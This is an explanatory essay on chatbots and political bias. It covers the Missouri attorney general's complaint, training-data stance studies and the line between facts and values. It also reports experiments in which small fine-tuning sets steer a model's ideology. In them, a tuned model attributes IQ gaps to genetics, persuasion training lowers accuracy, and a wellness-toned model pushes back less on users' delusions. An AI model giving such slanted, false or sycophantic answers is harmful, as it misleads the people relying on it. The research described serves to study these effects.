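# Political Disagreement Labeled as AI Model Error

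## How a political disagreement comes to be called a model error

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then attorney general of Missouri, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots' answers to the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Donald Trump last. In *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey's office called the request a "straightforward historical question" and the answers deeply misleading, because Trump had moved the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem and signed the Abraham Accords, which normalized relations between Israel and several Arab states. According to JTA's *Missouri's top lawyer threatens tech companies after AI chatbots rank Trump low*, the chatbots had cited Trump's use of the word "shylock", an old slur for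 Jewish moneylenders, and his association with the white nationalist Nick Fuentes.

Anyone can check the items on both lists, but the ranking depends on whether support for Israel counts as part of a record on antisemitism, and on how much weight a remark should get compared with a treaty. In a less noticed part of his complaint, Bailey also accused the chatbots of getting dates and other facts about America's founding wrong, which would be errors regardless of who complained about them.

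Disputes like this one have become common as people have started to get political information from chatbots. A government, a company or a campaign group describes a model's answer on a contested question as a factual mistake, or as a failure of alignment (the effort to make an AI system behave as the people responsible for it intend), and asks the developer to train the model to answer differently. Some of these complaints correctly identify a false answer, while others present the critics' own values as facts. A single complaint can do both, as Bailey's did, and its factual claims then have to be separated from its value judgments.

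### Where someone decides what counts as an error

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Developers call this stage pre-training. In a later stage, post-training, they adapt the model to answer questions and stop at a sensible point. People make choices throughout, and each choice affects which answers will later look like defects.

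*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled documents from the openly published training sets of three model families and used two other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about one pre-training document in twenty leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every set, by a factor of about 1.7 in the most even set and 6.3 in the most lopsided, a collection of example conversations for post-training. The study then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text and the models' answers had a correlation of 0.88. Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the answers, but the pattern was already present in most of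 the models before post-training.

A developer can't determine from those numbers what the ratio ought to be. A developer who aims for one to one is deciding that equal shares are correct, and also whose left and whose right to count. Ceron and colleagues deliberately write "stance" where many researchers write "bias", because people tend to hear "bias" as something that needs correcting.

Labels and ratings come next. Developers do much of post-training by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on chosen examples to change how it answers. People write some of those examples and rate competing answers, and they disagree more on some subjects than on others. When two annotators marked the political stance of the same 200 documents for Ceron and colleagues, their agreement was 0.89 for environmental protection and 0.48 for restrictive financial policy, on a scale where 1 is perfect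 and 0 is chance. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, write that developers usually take a majority vote or an average, so the finished dataset shows one label and no trace of the people who chose another. A model that gives the minority's answer then scores as wrong.

*Read Between the Lines* (2025), a test of political bias in Bangla news articles, is a clear case of political disagreement being counted as model error. Its "ground-truth" labels often force an article onto one side, and models that called such an article neutral were marked wrong. The researchers argue that a reader who knows the political tensions of the moment can see a slant in apparently balanced reporting, and they may well be right about particular articles. But the model has failed to match the annotators' reading of the article, which is a different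 failing from getting a date wrong.

Ratings from people are slow and expensive to collect, so developers usually train a separate reward model to score answers, and use its scores to train the main model. Whoever sets up the scoring decides what earns the highest mark. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually clear example. It used an existing model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the judge. For each topic, Gemini wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning "anchor" answer, then placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (left) to 5 (right). The reward was highest at 3, the midpoint between the anchors. The researchers multiplied that reward by a helpfulness score, so a refusal or an empty answer earned nothing, however balanced it was.

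In this setup, "balanced" means halfway between two texts that one company's model wrote on instruction. That is a sensible target for a question about tax policy. But if one of the texts denied a settled finding, the midpoint would be partly false, and the training would push the model toward it.

Other choices need no retraining. A system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message, can be enough to change the politics of an answer. Phan and colleagues produced both anchors with the same Gemini model by giving it different system prompts. An output filter is separate software that inspects a finished answer and can block or replace it. Brookings researchers gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, and Gemini consistently refused to answer, even when asked repeatedly.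 An outsider can't easily tell whether such a refusal comes from training, a system prompt or a filter. Brookings counts it as a safeguard, but a user who wanted an answer could just as reasonably call it a fault.

Finally, someone writes a test and decides what it will count as bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures bias in answers about international conflicts, has a judge model look for differences in how an answer portrays the two parties, such as "incident" against "massacre" or "may constitute violations" against "constitutes war crimes". Whether such a difference is a bias depends on what happened. If one side committed a massacre and the other didn't, using the same word for both would be inaccurate. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which tests how chatbots adapt to a user's politics, flags "normative bias" wherever an answer makes moral judgments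 that go beyond the evidence supplied. To apply that rule, a judge made up of language models has to decide where facts end and values begin.

In a comment to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, three American advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), conclude from this that no stage of making any model is purely factual, so there is no unaltered version to which a developer could return it. A model fresh from pre-training isn't one, because it reproduces patterns of language rather than describing the world, and it is no use for most tasks anyway. The groups add that "accuracy" can apply to a single fact in an answer but not to a model's behavior as a whole, much as nobody can say whether a search engine's ranking is accurate.

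The groups were writing to oppose a regulation, but their description of training is accurate. Even if people chose every step of a process, its results can still be tested and found false, and the groups themselves accept that individual statements can be wrong. A developer can also count those statements and report how many were wrong. The argument does rule out complaints that ask a developer to "restore the neutral model", since there never was one.

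### Four kinds of claim

An answer usually contains several claims, which can fail in different ways. A proposal to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour illustrates each.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settled empirical | The federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009. | The public record already does |
| Open empirical | A rise to $15 would reduce the number of jobs for teenagers. | Better evidence, perhaps |
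| Definitional | $15 an hour is a living wage. | Agreement on the term, then arithmetic |
| Value judgment | Employers ought to pay enough to live on. | Evidence alone cannot |

An empirical claim is one that evidence could show to be true or false, even if nobody has that evidence yet. A value judgment is about what is good, fair or ought to be done. Definitional claims are often mistaken for empirical ones because they appear alongside numbers. For example, full-time work at $7.25 an hour comes to $15,080 a year, but whether a person earning that is poor depends on how many people live on the money and where the speaker draws the poverty line.

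In practice, people mix these kinds of claim. "A $15 minimum wage would be a disaster for the low-paid" is a mixed claim because it joins an empirical claim to a value judgment or a disputed definition. Suppose economists agreed that in some town the increase would give a thousand workers an extra $3,000 a year each, and that forty others would lose their jobs. That would settle the empirical part, but two people could accept both figures and still disagree about "disaster", because one is thinking of the thousand and the other of the forty. If a chatbot endorses the sentence, a critic can fairly say that it has exaggerated the job losses. But a critic who marks the whole sentence "false" has also judged, without arguing for it, that forty lost jobs don't amount to a disaster.

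### How firm the borders are

In *An Observation which may be found of some importance*, a famous early statement of the border between facts and values, Hume noticed that writers on morality proceed for a while with "is" and "is not", then suddenly use "ought" in every sentence. He thought the change needed explaining. Philosophers now use "Hume's law" for the stricter claim that, trivial cases aside, no valid argument reaches a conclusion about values unless its premises already include a value. Bailey's argument runs from an embassy and a treaty to a place in a ranking, so it needs a premise about what those acts are worth, and the chatbots' argument needed a value premise too.

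Some words make the premise hard to see. Calling an act "bad" says almost nothing about what happened, but calling it "selfish" criticizes it and also says that the person put themselves ahead of others. Bernard Williams named such concepts "thick" in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* sets out the argument over whether they break Hume's law, which says that an evaluation can't be derived from description alone. Philippa Foot thought they did: if an act causes offense by showing a lack of respect, it is rude, and calling it rude criticizes it. The usual reply is to try the same inference with a word whose values one rejects, since a person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it as "lewd".

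John McDowell argued that someone who did not grasp the outlook behind a word like "lewd" could not predict which things its users would apply it to. If so, no neutral description picks out exactly the same cases. "Massacre", "racist" and "extremist" plausibly work this way. A fact-checker can establish how many people died and whether they were armed, and may still be unable to replace "massacre" with a neutral phrase that covers exactly the same events. According to the essay review *The Last Collapse?* (2022), Hilary Putnam concluded from such failures that philosophers had inflated a useful distinction between facts and values into a dichotomy. The distinction survives on Putnam's view, and it is enough for most disputes about chatbots. The date an embassy opened is still a matter of fact, even if "massacre" has no neutral equivalent.

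In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) contrasts two arguments about a painting. People who disagree over whether it is painted in oils can test the paint because they agree on what "oils" means, but people who disagree over whether it is a work of art don't agree on what "work of art" means. Gallie thought that the proper use of some concepts, including "art" and "democracy", is permanently in dispute. People use such a concept to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank in different orders and which may need rethinking as circumstances change. Each side also knows that others use the word differently and defends its own use against theirs.

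Gallie illustrates this with a bowling championship without scores or judges. One team prizes speed, another direction, another spin, and each team's supporters insist that it plays the game best. Gallie argues that the teams are playing one game, not several that need different names, because they all trace their play back to an example they all admire and are arguing about how to carry it on. This gives a rough test for political words. If two sides only mean different things by "living wage", a clear definition ends the argument. But if both claim to carry on the same tradition, as with "democracy", whoever defines the word in a rating guide takes a side. "Neutrality" may be another such word, since, as Brookings notes, no definition of it is widely accepted across disciplines.

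The line between open and settled findings also moves, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain and somebody has to decide when there is enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but they can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound with less. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

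Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses but assign them probabilities and leave the decisions to the people who must act. The same batch of polio vaccine, for example, might be safe enough for pet monkeys but not for children. Rudner had anticipated this objection and held that announcing a probability means accepting a hypothesis about the probability. Philosophers still disagree about who was right. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, extends Rudner's argument to earlier steps such as choosing a method and classifying data. She points out that, with any given test, demanding stricter proof means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and only a better test reduces both. She also holds that values may affect how much evidence people require but never count as evidence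 themselves.

A chatbot can take Jeffrey's advice and give a probability, at least when the user will accept one. More often it either asserts a claim or hedges. Its developers have then set a threshold for how probable a claim must be before the chatbot asserts it, whether or not they thought about it. A critic who worries more about the kind of mistake that threshold makes more likely will call the answer wrong.

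### Three moves and their reverse

In the Missouri letters, Bailey treated a value judgment as a false statement of fact. He cited true statements about Trump's record but did not say how they should be weighed to give Trump a better rank. People of any political view can do the same, as when a campaigner reports "the minimum wage should stay where it is" as misinformation.

Treating an open question as settled is harder to spot when the question is empirical. Suppose a developer's guide tells raters to mark down every answer that predicts large job losses from a $15 minimum wage, or every answer that predicts small ones. Later evidence might support either guide. Until it does, training on those ratings makes the model sound surer than the research allows. Rudner's point suggests that the guide's writers may have settled the question early because they feared one mistake more than the other.

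The remaining way to call a political disagreement a model error is to describe a political lean as an alignment failure. A political lean is a consistent tendency of a model's answers to favor one side, and it can appear in answers that contain no false statements. Phan and colleagues make a version of this argument that is worth taking seriously. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it wrote a ten-point critique. When they made the same request about Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and offered narrower criticisms. They object to the inconsistency, and say that a strong stance is not necessarily a bias. If a developer has promised to treat such requests alike, the inconsistency is a failure by the developer's own standard, regardless of the merits of either religion.

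The researchers applied their correction to a small open model, Qwen3-14B, and used a different judge model to score the results. The trained model's score for symmetrical rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. The correction depended on value judgments. Someone had to decide that Obama and Reagan are counterparts, and that gun control pairs with Second Amendment rights. The researchers also report, as an improvement, that the trained model came closer to valuing the lives of different racial groups equally. Almost everyone will agree that this is better, but it is still a moral standard, and the scores don't measure whether it is the right one.

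People also do the reverse and defend a factual error as a "viewpoint". Social networks offer a precedent. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* notes that after years of conservative complaints about bias, YouTube stopped removing videos that falsely claim widespread fraud in the 2020 US election. A company can have decent reasons to host a video that makes a false claim, but a chatbot makes its claims itself. If it tells a user that opinions differ on whether fraud decided that election, it presents a settled empirical question as a value judgment, and a complaint about the answer would be correct even if it came from a partisan.

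In any such case, a reader can ask which parts of the disputed answer were factual, who decided it was an error, and what changed in the model afterwards. In Missouri, the embassy, the treaty and the founding dates were factual, but the ranking was not. Bailey, an elected official with the power to enforce consumer-protection law, decided that the answer was an error. Platformer points out that he had also been a lead plaintiff in a suit against the federal government for pressing social networks to remove posts. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told the newsletter that he could not use the threat of an investigation to change how a company's product ranks a president. Bailey demanded explanations and internal records but did not prescribe a new answer. Brookings later ran its quizzes and found no meaningful rightward shift in the mainstream chatbots except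 Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bailey had not sent xAI a letter.

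## Training experiments: models tuned to an ideology and models tuned for truth

The chatbots in Bailey's complaint did not move to the right, but moving one is easy and inexpensive. David Rozado, a researcher at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, did it within three months of ChatGPT's release for less than $300 of computing. He reported in *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a brief for the Manhattan Institute think tank, that he first gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, questionnaires that place respondents on a political map. Fourteen classed its answers as left-leaning and one as moderate. He then trained a related model to lean right and named it, half-jokingly, RightWingGPT.

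Other researchers have since trained models to prefer true statements, with no political aim, and measured the effect on their political lean. Together, these experiments test the assumption behind many complaints about chatbots that a model with a political lean must have got something wrong, and that removing the lean would correct the error.

### RightWingGPT and its companions

Rozado began by specifying the politics he wanted. The model was to favor the traditional family and Christian values, low taxes and free markets, a bigger defense budget, patriotism, and giving up some civil liberties for protection against crime and terrorism. Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes him explaining that he chose this combination because it would place the model roughly opposite ChatGPT on a two-axis political chart. "Right-wing" here therefore meant the opposite of ChatGPT, and plenty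 of conservatives would reject some of the model's positions, such as its military interventionism.

Rozado then assembled 354 right-leaning answers to questions from political tests and 224 longer answers to political questions. He chose them by hand, drawing partly on writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He used an OpenAI model to generate rephrased versions, which brought the total to 5,282 question-and-answer pairs, according to a copy of his announcement on the forum Scanalyst. He created RightWingGPT by using these pairs to fine-tune Davinci, an OpenAI model that shares a recent ancestor with ChatGPT. RightWingGPT consistently scored right of center on political tests not used in its training. Rozado published charts rather than scores, so readers can only estimate the size of the shift.

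For *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado fine-tuned three versions of a newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo. This time he trained them on published writing, plus answers that gpt-3.5-turbo wrote in each model's intended style.

| Model | Main published sources | Text snippets | Tokens (words or parts of words) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeftWingGPT | *The Atlantic*, *The New Yorker*, books by Bill McKibben and Joseph Stiglitz | 34,434 | 7.6 million |
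| RightWingGPT | *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, books by Scruton and Sowell | 31,848 | 6.8 million |
| DepolarizingGPT | The Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank, and Steve McIntosh's *Developmental Politics* | 14,293 | 17.1 million |

Rozado's charts show that after two passes through the data, the left-wing and right-wing models had moved to their intended sides and DepolarizingGPT sat closer to the middle. He also pointed out that a model can get a middling score either by giving moderate answers throughout, as DepolarizingGPT did, or by giving strong answers in both directions that cancel out. DepolarizingGPT's moderation came largely from one think tank's account of how left and right ought to fit together, which is also a political position that Rozado had to choose, as he did the other two.

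In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) tested the left-wing and right-wing models again, using more measures. He counted how often they used phrases typical of Democrats in Congress ("gun violence") or of Republicans ("balanced budget"), had another model classify their policy recommendations, measured how warmly they wrote about 290 public figures, and repeated the orientation tests. The two models were further from the center than any others he tested. RightWingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, while LeftWingGPT favored Democratic phrases much more strongly. Rozado suggests this may be because the Democratic phrases are more common in everyday English.

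These results don't measure accuracy, since a model that writes "balanced budget" more often hasn't made a mistake. In his 2023 brief, Rozado sensibly distinguished facts from values, arguing that a chatbot may properly deny that vaccines cause autism but should not take sides on abortion or the death penalty. He did not test whether RightWingGPT still answered the vaccine question correctly. And because the training data covered politics in general, his experiments can't show whether a lean learned on one subject would spread to another.

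### PoliTune

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) automated most of what Rozado had done by hand. Its right-leaning data came from posts on Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and its left-leaning data came from posts in Democratic-aligned forums on Reddit. A large open model, Llama3-70B, graded each post from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no political content, 1 meant politics from the opposite side, and 2 or 3 meant the post was usable. The same model then wrote an instruction that each usable post could answer. This produced 9,000 right-leaning examples and 11,000 left-leaning ones.

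Social media posts are messy training data, and models tuned on them produced messy text. So the researchers also had Llama3-70B write two cleaner replies to each instruction, one from the target side and one from the opposing side, and kept 2,800 such sets for the right and 2,300 for the left. They trained on these sets with direct preference optimization, a method that makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. They tuned two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, on a single Nvidia A40 graphics processor, using LoRA, a technique that trains a small number of added parameters instead of altering the whole model.

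To track the change, they had GPT-4 grade answers to prompts, such as a request for an opinion of Donald Trump, on a scale from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). The right-tuned Llama model's scores rose close to 20. On the Political Compass, an orientation test that Rozado also used, both the left-tuned and right-tuned models moved in the intended direction. These results also appear only as charts, and the grading used five prompts, one of which is a duplicate. The Political Compass is also an unreliable measure. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that prompt wording and fine-tuning each significantly changed a model's score, and that the effect of each depended on the other.

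Agiza and colleagues did not test factual accuracy, but their published examples contain more than values. In one, the instruction is to explain how to check that sources on geopolitical history are credible. The preferred right-leaning reply recommends Fox News, Breitbart and think tanks that share the speaker's values. The rejected reply recommends cross-checking several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. Whichever outlets deserve trust, training on this pair teaches a model to choose sources by agreement and to avoid cross-checking, which is a poor way to find out what happened. A left-tuned model opposed the death penalty partly because it "fails to deter crime", an empirical claim that researchers still dispute. Data that teaches a model to argue for one side will usually teach it that side's factual claims too.

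### Spread to other subjects

RightWingGPT and PoliTune are now outdated, as are the models they were built on. Later experiments needed far less data, and several trained models on one subject and tested them on another.

For *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024), Chen, He and colleagues wrote roughly 6,000 questions on six topics and had GPT-4 answer each from a left-leaning and a right-leaning perspective. They tuned a model on one topic, after removing any training question that touched another, and then tested it on all six. Their score was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. Tuning GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race made it lean strongly right on science. A hundred examples were enough, and the effect persisted when partisan examples made up only 2% of the training data. The science questions were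 based on opinion surveys, so a rightward shift on them does not mean that the model had started getting science wrong. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reported that two to three dozen examples were enough.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside the models for the cause of this spread between topics. They tuned a left and a right version of a model on each of Chen and colleagues' six topics and compared how active each artificial neuron was in the two versions. About 4% of neurons, which the researchers called general political neurons, differed markedly on every topic. Fewer than 1% were specific to particular topics. When the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-tuned model into the original Llama-3.1-8B, the original's answers moved right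 on every topic. Copying the activity of topic-specific neurons mainly changed answers on that topic. Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spread by only 20% on average. These neurons are evidently part of the mechanism, but a developer couldn't rely on freezing them to confine a correction to its intended topic.

In the most detailed successor, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (July 2026), Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. They prepared right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced versions of the answers, all factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. A judge model then scored the politics of the tuned models' answers on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment.

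| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Examples | Average shift on untrained subjects (negative is rightward) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | +0.17 |
| Right-leaning business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Left-leaning business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| Human-resources advice stressing systemic causes | 50 | +0.15 |

The last three rows matter most for ordinary developers, because a company could easily tune a model on similar material without any political purpose. The balanced economics data also moved the model slightly to the right of the original. A developer who used that data to remove a lean would have shifted the model while believing the data was neutral.

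The size of these shifts depends on how they are measured. On an independent benchmark built from opinion surveys, the original model scored 0.05, the right-tuned model 0.01 and the left-tuned model 0.07. The effect was also weaker in a smaller Google model, Gemma-3 12B, at −0.04 and +0.09. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data removed about half of the leftward shift and most of the rightward one. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the judge with multiple-choice questions, but they tested only one training method and only models that answer without an extended reasoning stage.

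Fine-tuning on one subject does not always shift a model's answers on other subjects in the direction a person would predict. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, one tuned to prefer coastal sports teams and the other southern ones. The hypothesis was that the coastal model would turn liberal and the southern one conservative. The two gave similar answers to most of nine questions fixed in advance, with no clear lean either way, although both occasionally took radical positions. Graham and colleagues offer a simple test that developers can run before fine-tuning, in which they put five of the training examples into the system prompt and see which way the answers move. Fine-tuning usually moved the answers further in the same direction, but it also changed them on some subjects where the prompt had no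 effect.

### When the facts move too

Graham and colleagues come closer than the earlier studies to showing whether political tuning changes factual answers. Their politically tuned models scored within one percentage point of the original model on a standard set of school mathematics problems. A developer who ran only that check would conclude that the tuning had changed only the model's opinions.

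The models' answers suggest that tuning on economics also affected their factual claims about subjects the training data didn't cover. The researchers asked a version tuned on right-leaning economics, in a conversational tone, about the work of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for controversial writing on race and IQ. It attributed 70 to 80% of the gap between Black and white Americans' IQ scores to genetic differences. That is an empirical claim without good evidence, and the original model had been dismissive of the idea. The left-tuned model, asked to make the best case for violent revolution, made a factual claim about history, writing that nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains.

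Those were some of the worst answers to prompts that invited extreme ones. Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions that didn't invite extreme answers, of the form "What do you think about [group]?" The model tuned on right-leaning economics still gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and the original model never did, so the problem was not confined to leading questions. The 28% is not an error rate, because "extreme" covers values as well as facts.

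A much larger experiment tested training for persuasion rather than ideology. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue political issues with nearly 77,000 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and prompting by as much as 27%. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also reduced accuracy. Developers who reward something other than accuracy can apparently make their models less accurate without intending to.

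### Reward models trained on truth

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, then tested which political statements those models preferred.

Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers, adjusting it until the better answer in each pair tends to get the higher score. The usual penalty is −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the better and worse answers, and σ turns the difference into a probability. The penalty shrinks as r₁ − r₂ grows. Fulay and colleagues paired true answers with false ones and counted the true answer as better, regardless of which one people preferred.

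The researchers used four sources of pairs. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022, contains questions on many subjects, designed to draw out falsehoods that models learn from human writing. FEVER contains claims about people, places and other entities in Wikipedia, and SciQ contains science questions. The fourth source was a set of 4,000 plain true and false statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. The researchers trained separate reward models on each source, starting from models in the open Pythia family with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each of the 12 combinations five times on different portions of the data.

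For the political test, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and kept as similar as possible in length and style. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements got the higher average score. The gap was usually wider for larger models.

Its size varied a good deal by topic. The researchers ran a regression that estimated one general preference for left or right and an adjustment for each of 15 topics. Adding the two together gives these gaps for some of them:

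| Topic | Side with the higher reward | Gap in reward points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor unions | Left | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | Left | 0.12 |
| Renewable energy | Left | 0.11 |
| Immigration | Left | 0.10 |
| Climate change | Left | 0.07 |
| Minimum wage | Left | 0.01 |
| Taxation | Right | 0.03 |
| Death penalty | Right | 0.15 |

Reward scores have no natural unit, so they are useful mainly for comparing topics. The right-leaning statements also scored higher on education, higher education and healthcare, by very small margins. The paper names climate among the topics with an especially strong lean, which better describes three existing reward models that Fulay and colleagues also tested. Other developers had trained those models on human preferences. All three leaned left, and climate was one of their most lopsided topics.

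The researchers were surprised by the result, so they searched the truth data for political keywords and read the matches. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each of the other sources. The science questions included 35 about the environment, one of which gave human actions as the main cause of recent global warming. The researchers removed the political items before training the models reported above. They also used GPT-3.5 to screen 1,000 examples from each source and again found very little political content.

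### Where a lean could come from

Critics of complaints about left-leaning chatbots argue that the facts favor the left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) makes the most ambitious version of this argument. It starts from the premise that developers train models to be honest and harmless. Hagendorff argues that honesty requires accepting the scientific consensus on matters such as climate change and vaccines, which the far right is more likely to reject, and that harmlessness requires avoiding hate speech and exclusion, which is a progressive priority. Hagendorff concludes that a properly aligned model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment.

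Hagendorff's argument about honesty is partly right. If one party's supporters deny a settled finding, a model that states the finding will disagree with them more often, and a critic who counts that as bias makes a factual error. But Hagendorff cites Fulay and colleagues in support, and their results fit his explanation badly. They had removed the obvious climate questions. The strongest lean they found was on labor unions, where the dispute is mostly about values and open economic questions. They found almost no lean on healthcare, where he would expect the scientific consensus to help the left.

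Hagendorff's argument about harmlessness is about values from the start. He grants that conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, and that developers' guidelines leave these out. A model trained on such guidelines will lean left because of the values its developers chose. Hagendorff defends that choice, but any defense of it has to rest on moral grounds.

The truth labels may also be slanted, even if every one is correct, because a dataset's compilers may have collected more of one side's favorite misconceptions than the other's. TruthfulQA is the most exposed to this problem because its makers looked for common falsehoods. The audit by Fulay and colleagues would catch a question about tax policy but might miss one about a health myth popular on one side. The statements that GPT-4 and Gemini wrote have a different weakness, which is that some are matters of opinion.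 The researchers inspected several hundred and judged 90 to 95% to be objectively true or false. Still, slanted labels are unlikely to explain the whole result, since the lean appeared across four sources that different people and models had compiled in different ways.

The models might also have been rewarding style. If false statements in the training data used "not" more often, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could score right-leaning statements lower without learning anything about truth. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a much cruder model that used only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the political pattern on the GPT-4 and Gemini statements, so style is a plausible explanation there, but it did not reproduce the pattern on the other three sources.

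That test rules out simple word patterns, but tone can affect a model in other ways. Graham and colleagues tuned one version of GPT-4.1 on food-safety answers that were scientifically accurate but written in the voice of a wellness magazine. The model then became less likely to challenge users who described dangerous delusions, and its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Graham and colleagues think the model infers from the tone what sort of person is writing and adopts that character on other subjects too. Textbook and encyclopedia prose could similarly have moved the reward models to the left, if such prose is associated with left-leaning authors. Nobody has shown that it did, and tuning GPT-4.1 on the balanced economics answers, which were also written in academic prose, moved it to the right.

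The remaining possibility is that the lean came from the pre-trained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. Their values differed in ways that traced back to the pre-trained models, and the differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on each base with the same data. All 12 of Fulay and colleagues' combinations began with Pythia. Ceron and colleagues counted about 2.5 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in The Pile, the collection of text used to train Pythia. The truth training may have brought out a preference that was already there. Training the same Pythia models on the same pairs with the true and false labels shuffled would help test this. If the lean remained, truth could not be the cause. Fulay and colleagues report no such test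 and leave the source of the lean open. Of these explanations, inheritance seems the most likely to account for a lean that appears across unrelated datasets and grows with model size, but the evidence is incomplete.

Studies disagree about when chatbots acquire their political leanings. Ceron and colleagues found that most models' stances already matched the training text before any post-training. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three model families before and after post-training and found that the untuned versions were mostly near the center, with a clear partisan pattern only in the tuned ones. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports much the same, and that even the most left-leaning models it tested were far from extreme.

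Part of the conflict is probably about measurement. Models that have only been pre-trained are bad at answering questionnaires. When Rozado gave such models political tests in his 2024 study, 42% of their responses were unusable, and their scores were similar to those of random answers, which land near the center. When he later examined longer text written by such models, he found a mild lean to the left. Pre-training may therefore produce a weak and inconsistent lean, which post-training makes stronger and more coherent. Rozado lists several ways this could happen unintentionally, including through the instructions given to human raters and through training new models on text from ChatGPT, which would pass on its politics.

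### Lean and error

A political lean is therefore poor evidence of error. Graham and colleagues produced one by training on economics answers that were defensible on the facts, and Fulay and colleagues produced one by training on pairs whose labels were almost all correct. In neither case had anyone taught the model a falsehood. A critic who believes that a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot is getting things wrong has to identify the wrong statements, as Bailey did with the dates about America's founding. A lean isn't evidence of accuracy either. A reward model's preference for pro-union statements after training on science questions doesn't show that unions are good.

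Removing a political lean is different from correcting an error, and it can cause new errors. If a developer tunes a left-leaning chatbot until tests place it in the center, nothing in the tuning protects answers about vaccines that were right beforehand. The training target can also have unintended effects. When Phan and colleagues trained a model to treat the two sides alike, rewarding only matched tone pushed it toward hedging and refusing, while rewarding only helpfulness pushed it toward uncritical support for whatever position the prompt requested. Combining the rewards prevented both problems, but neither reward measures truth, so a model could earn full marks for two equally helpful and equally inaccurate answers.

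To show that a political correction made a model more accurate, a developer would have to ask the same factual questions before and after the change, including some on politically charged subjects that the training never touched. Neither Rozado nor Agiza and colleagues did this for their models. It is fair to ask the same of companies that retrain models for political reasons, as Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model and xAI has done with Grok. Rozado has since worked with the psychologist Philip Tetlock on a way to score facts and values separately. General ability tests are not enough, since one version of GPT-4.1 stayed within a percentage point of its earlier score on school arithmetic but began explaining racial gaps in IQ scores by genetics.

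## Misinformation as an official AI risk, and the plan to strike it from the list

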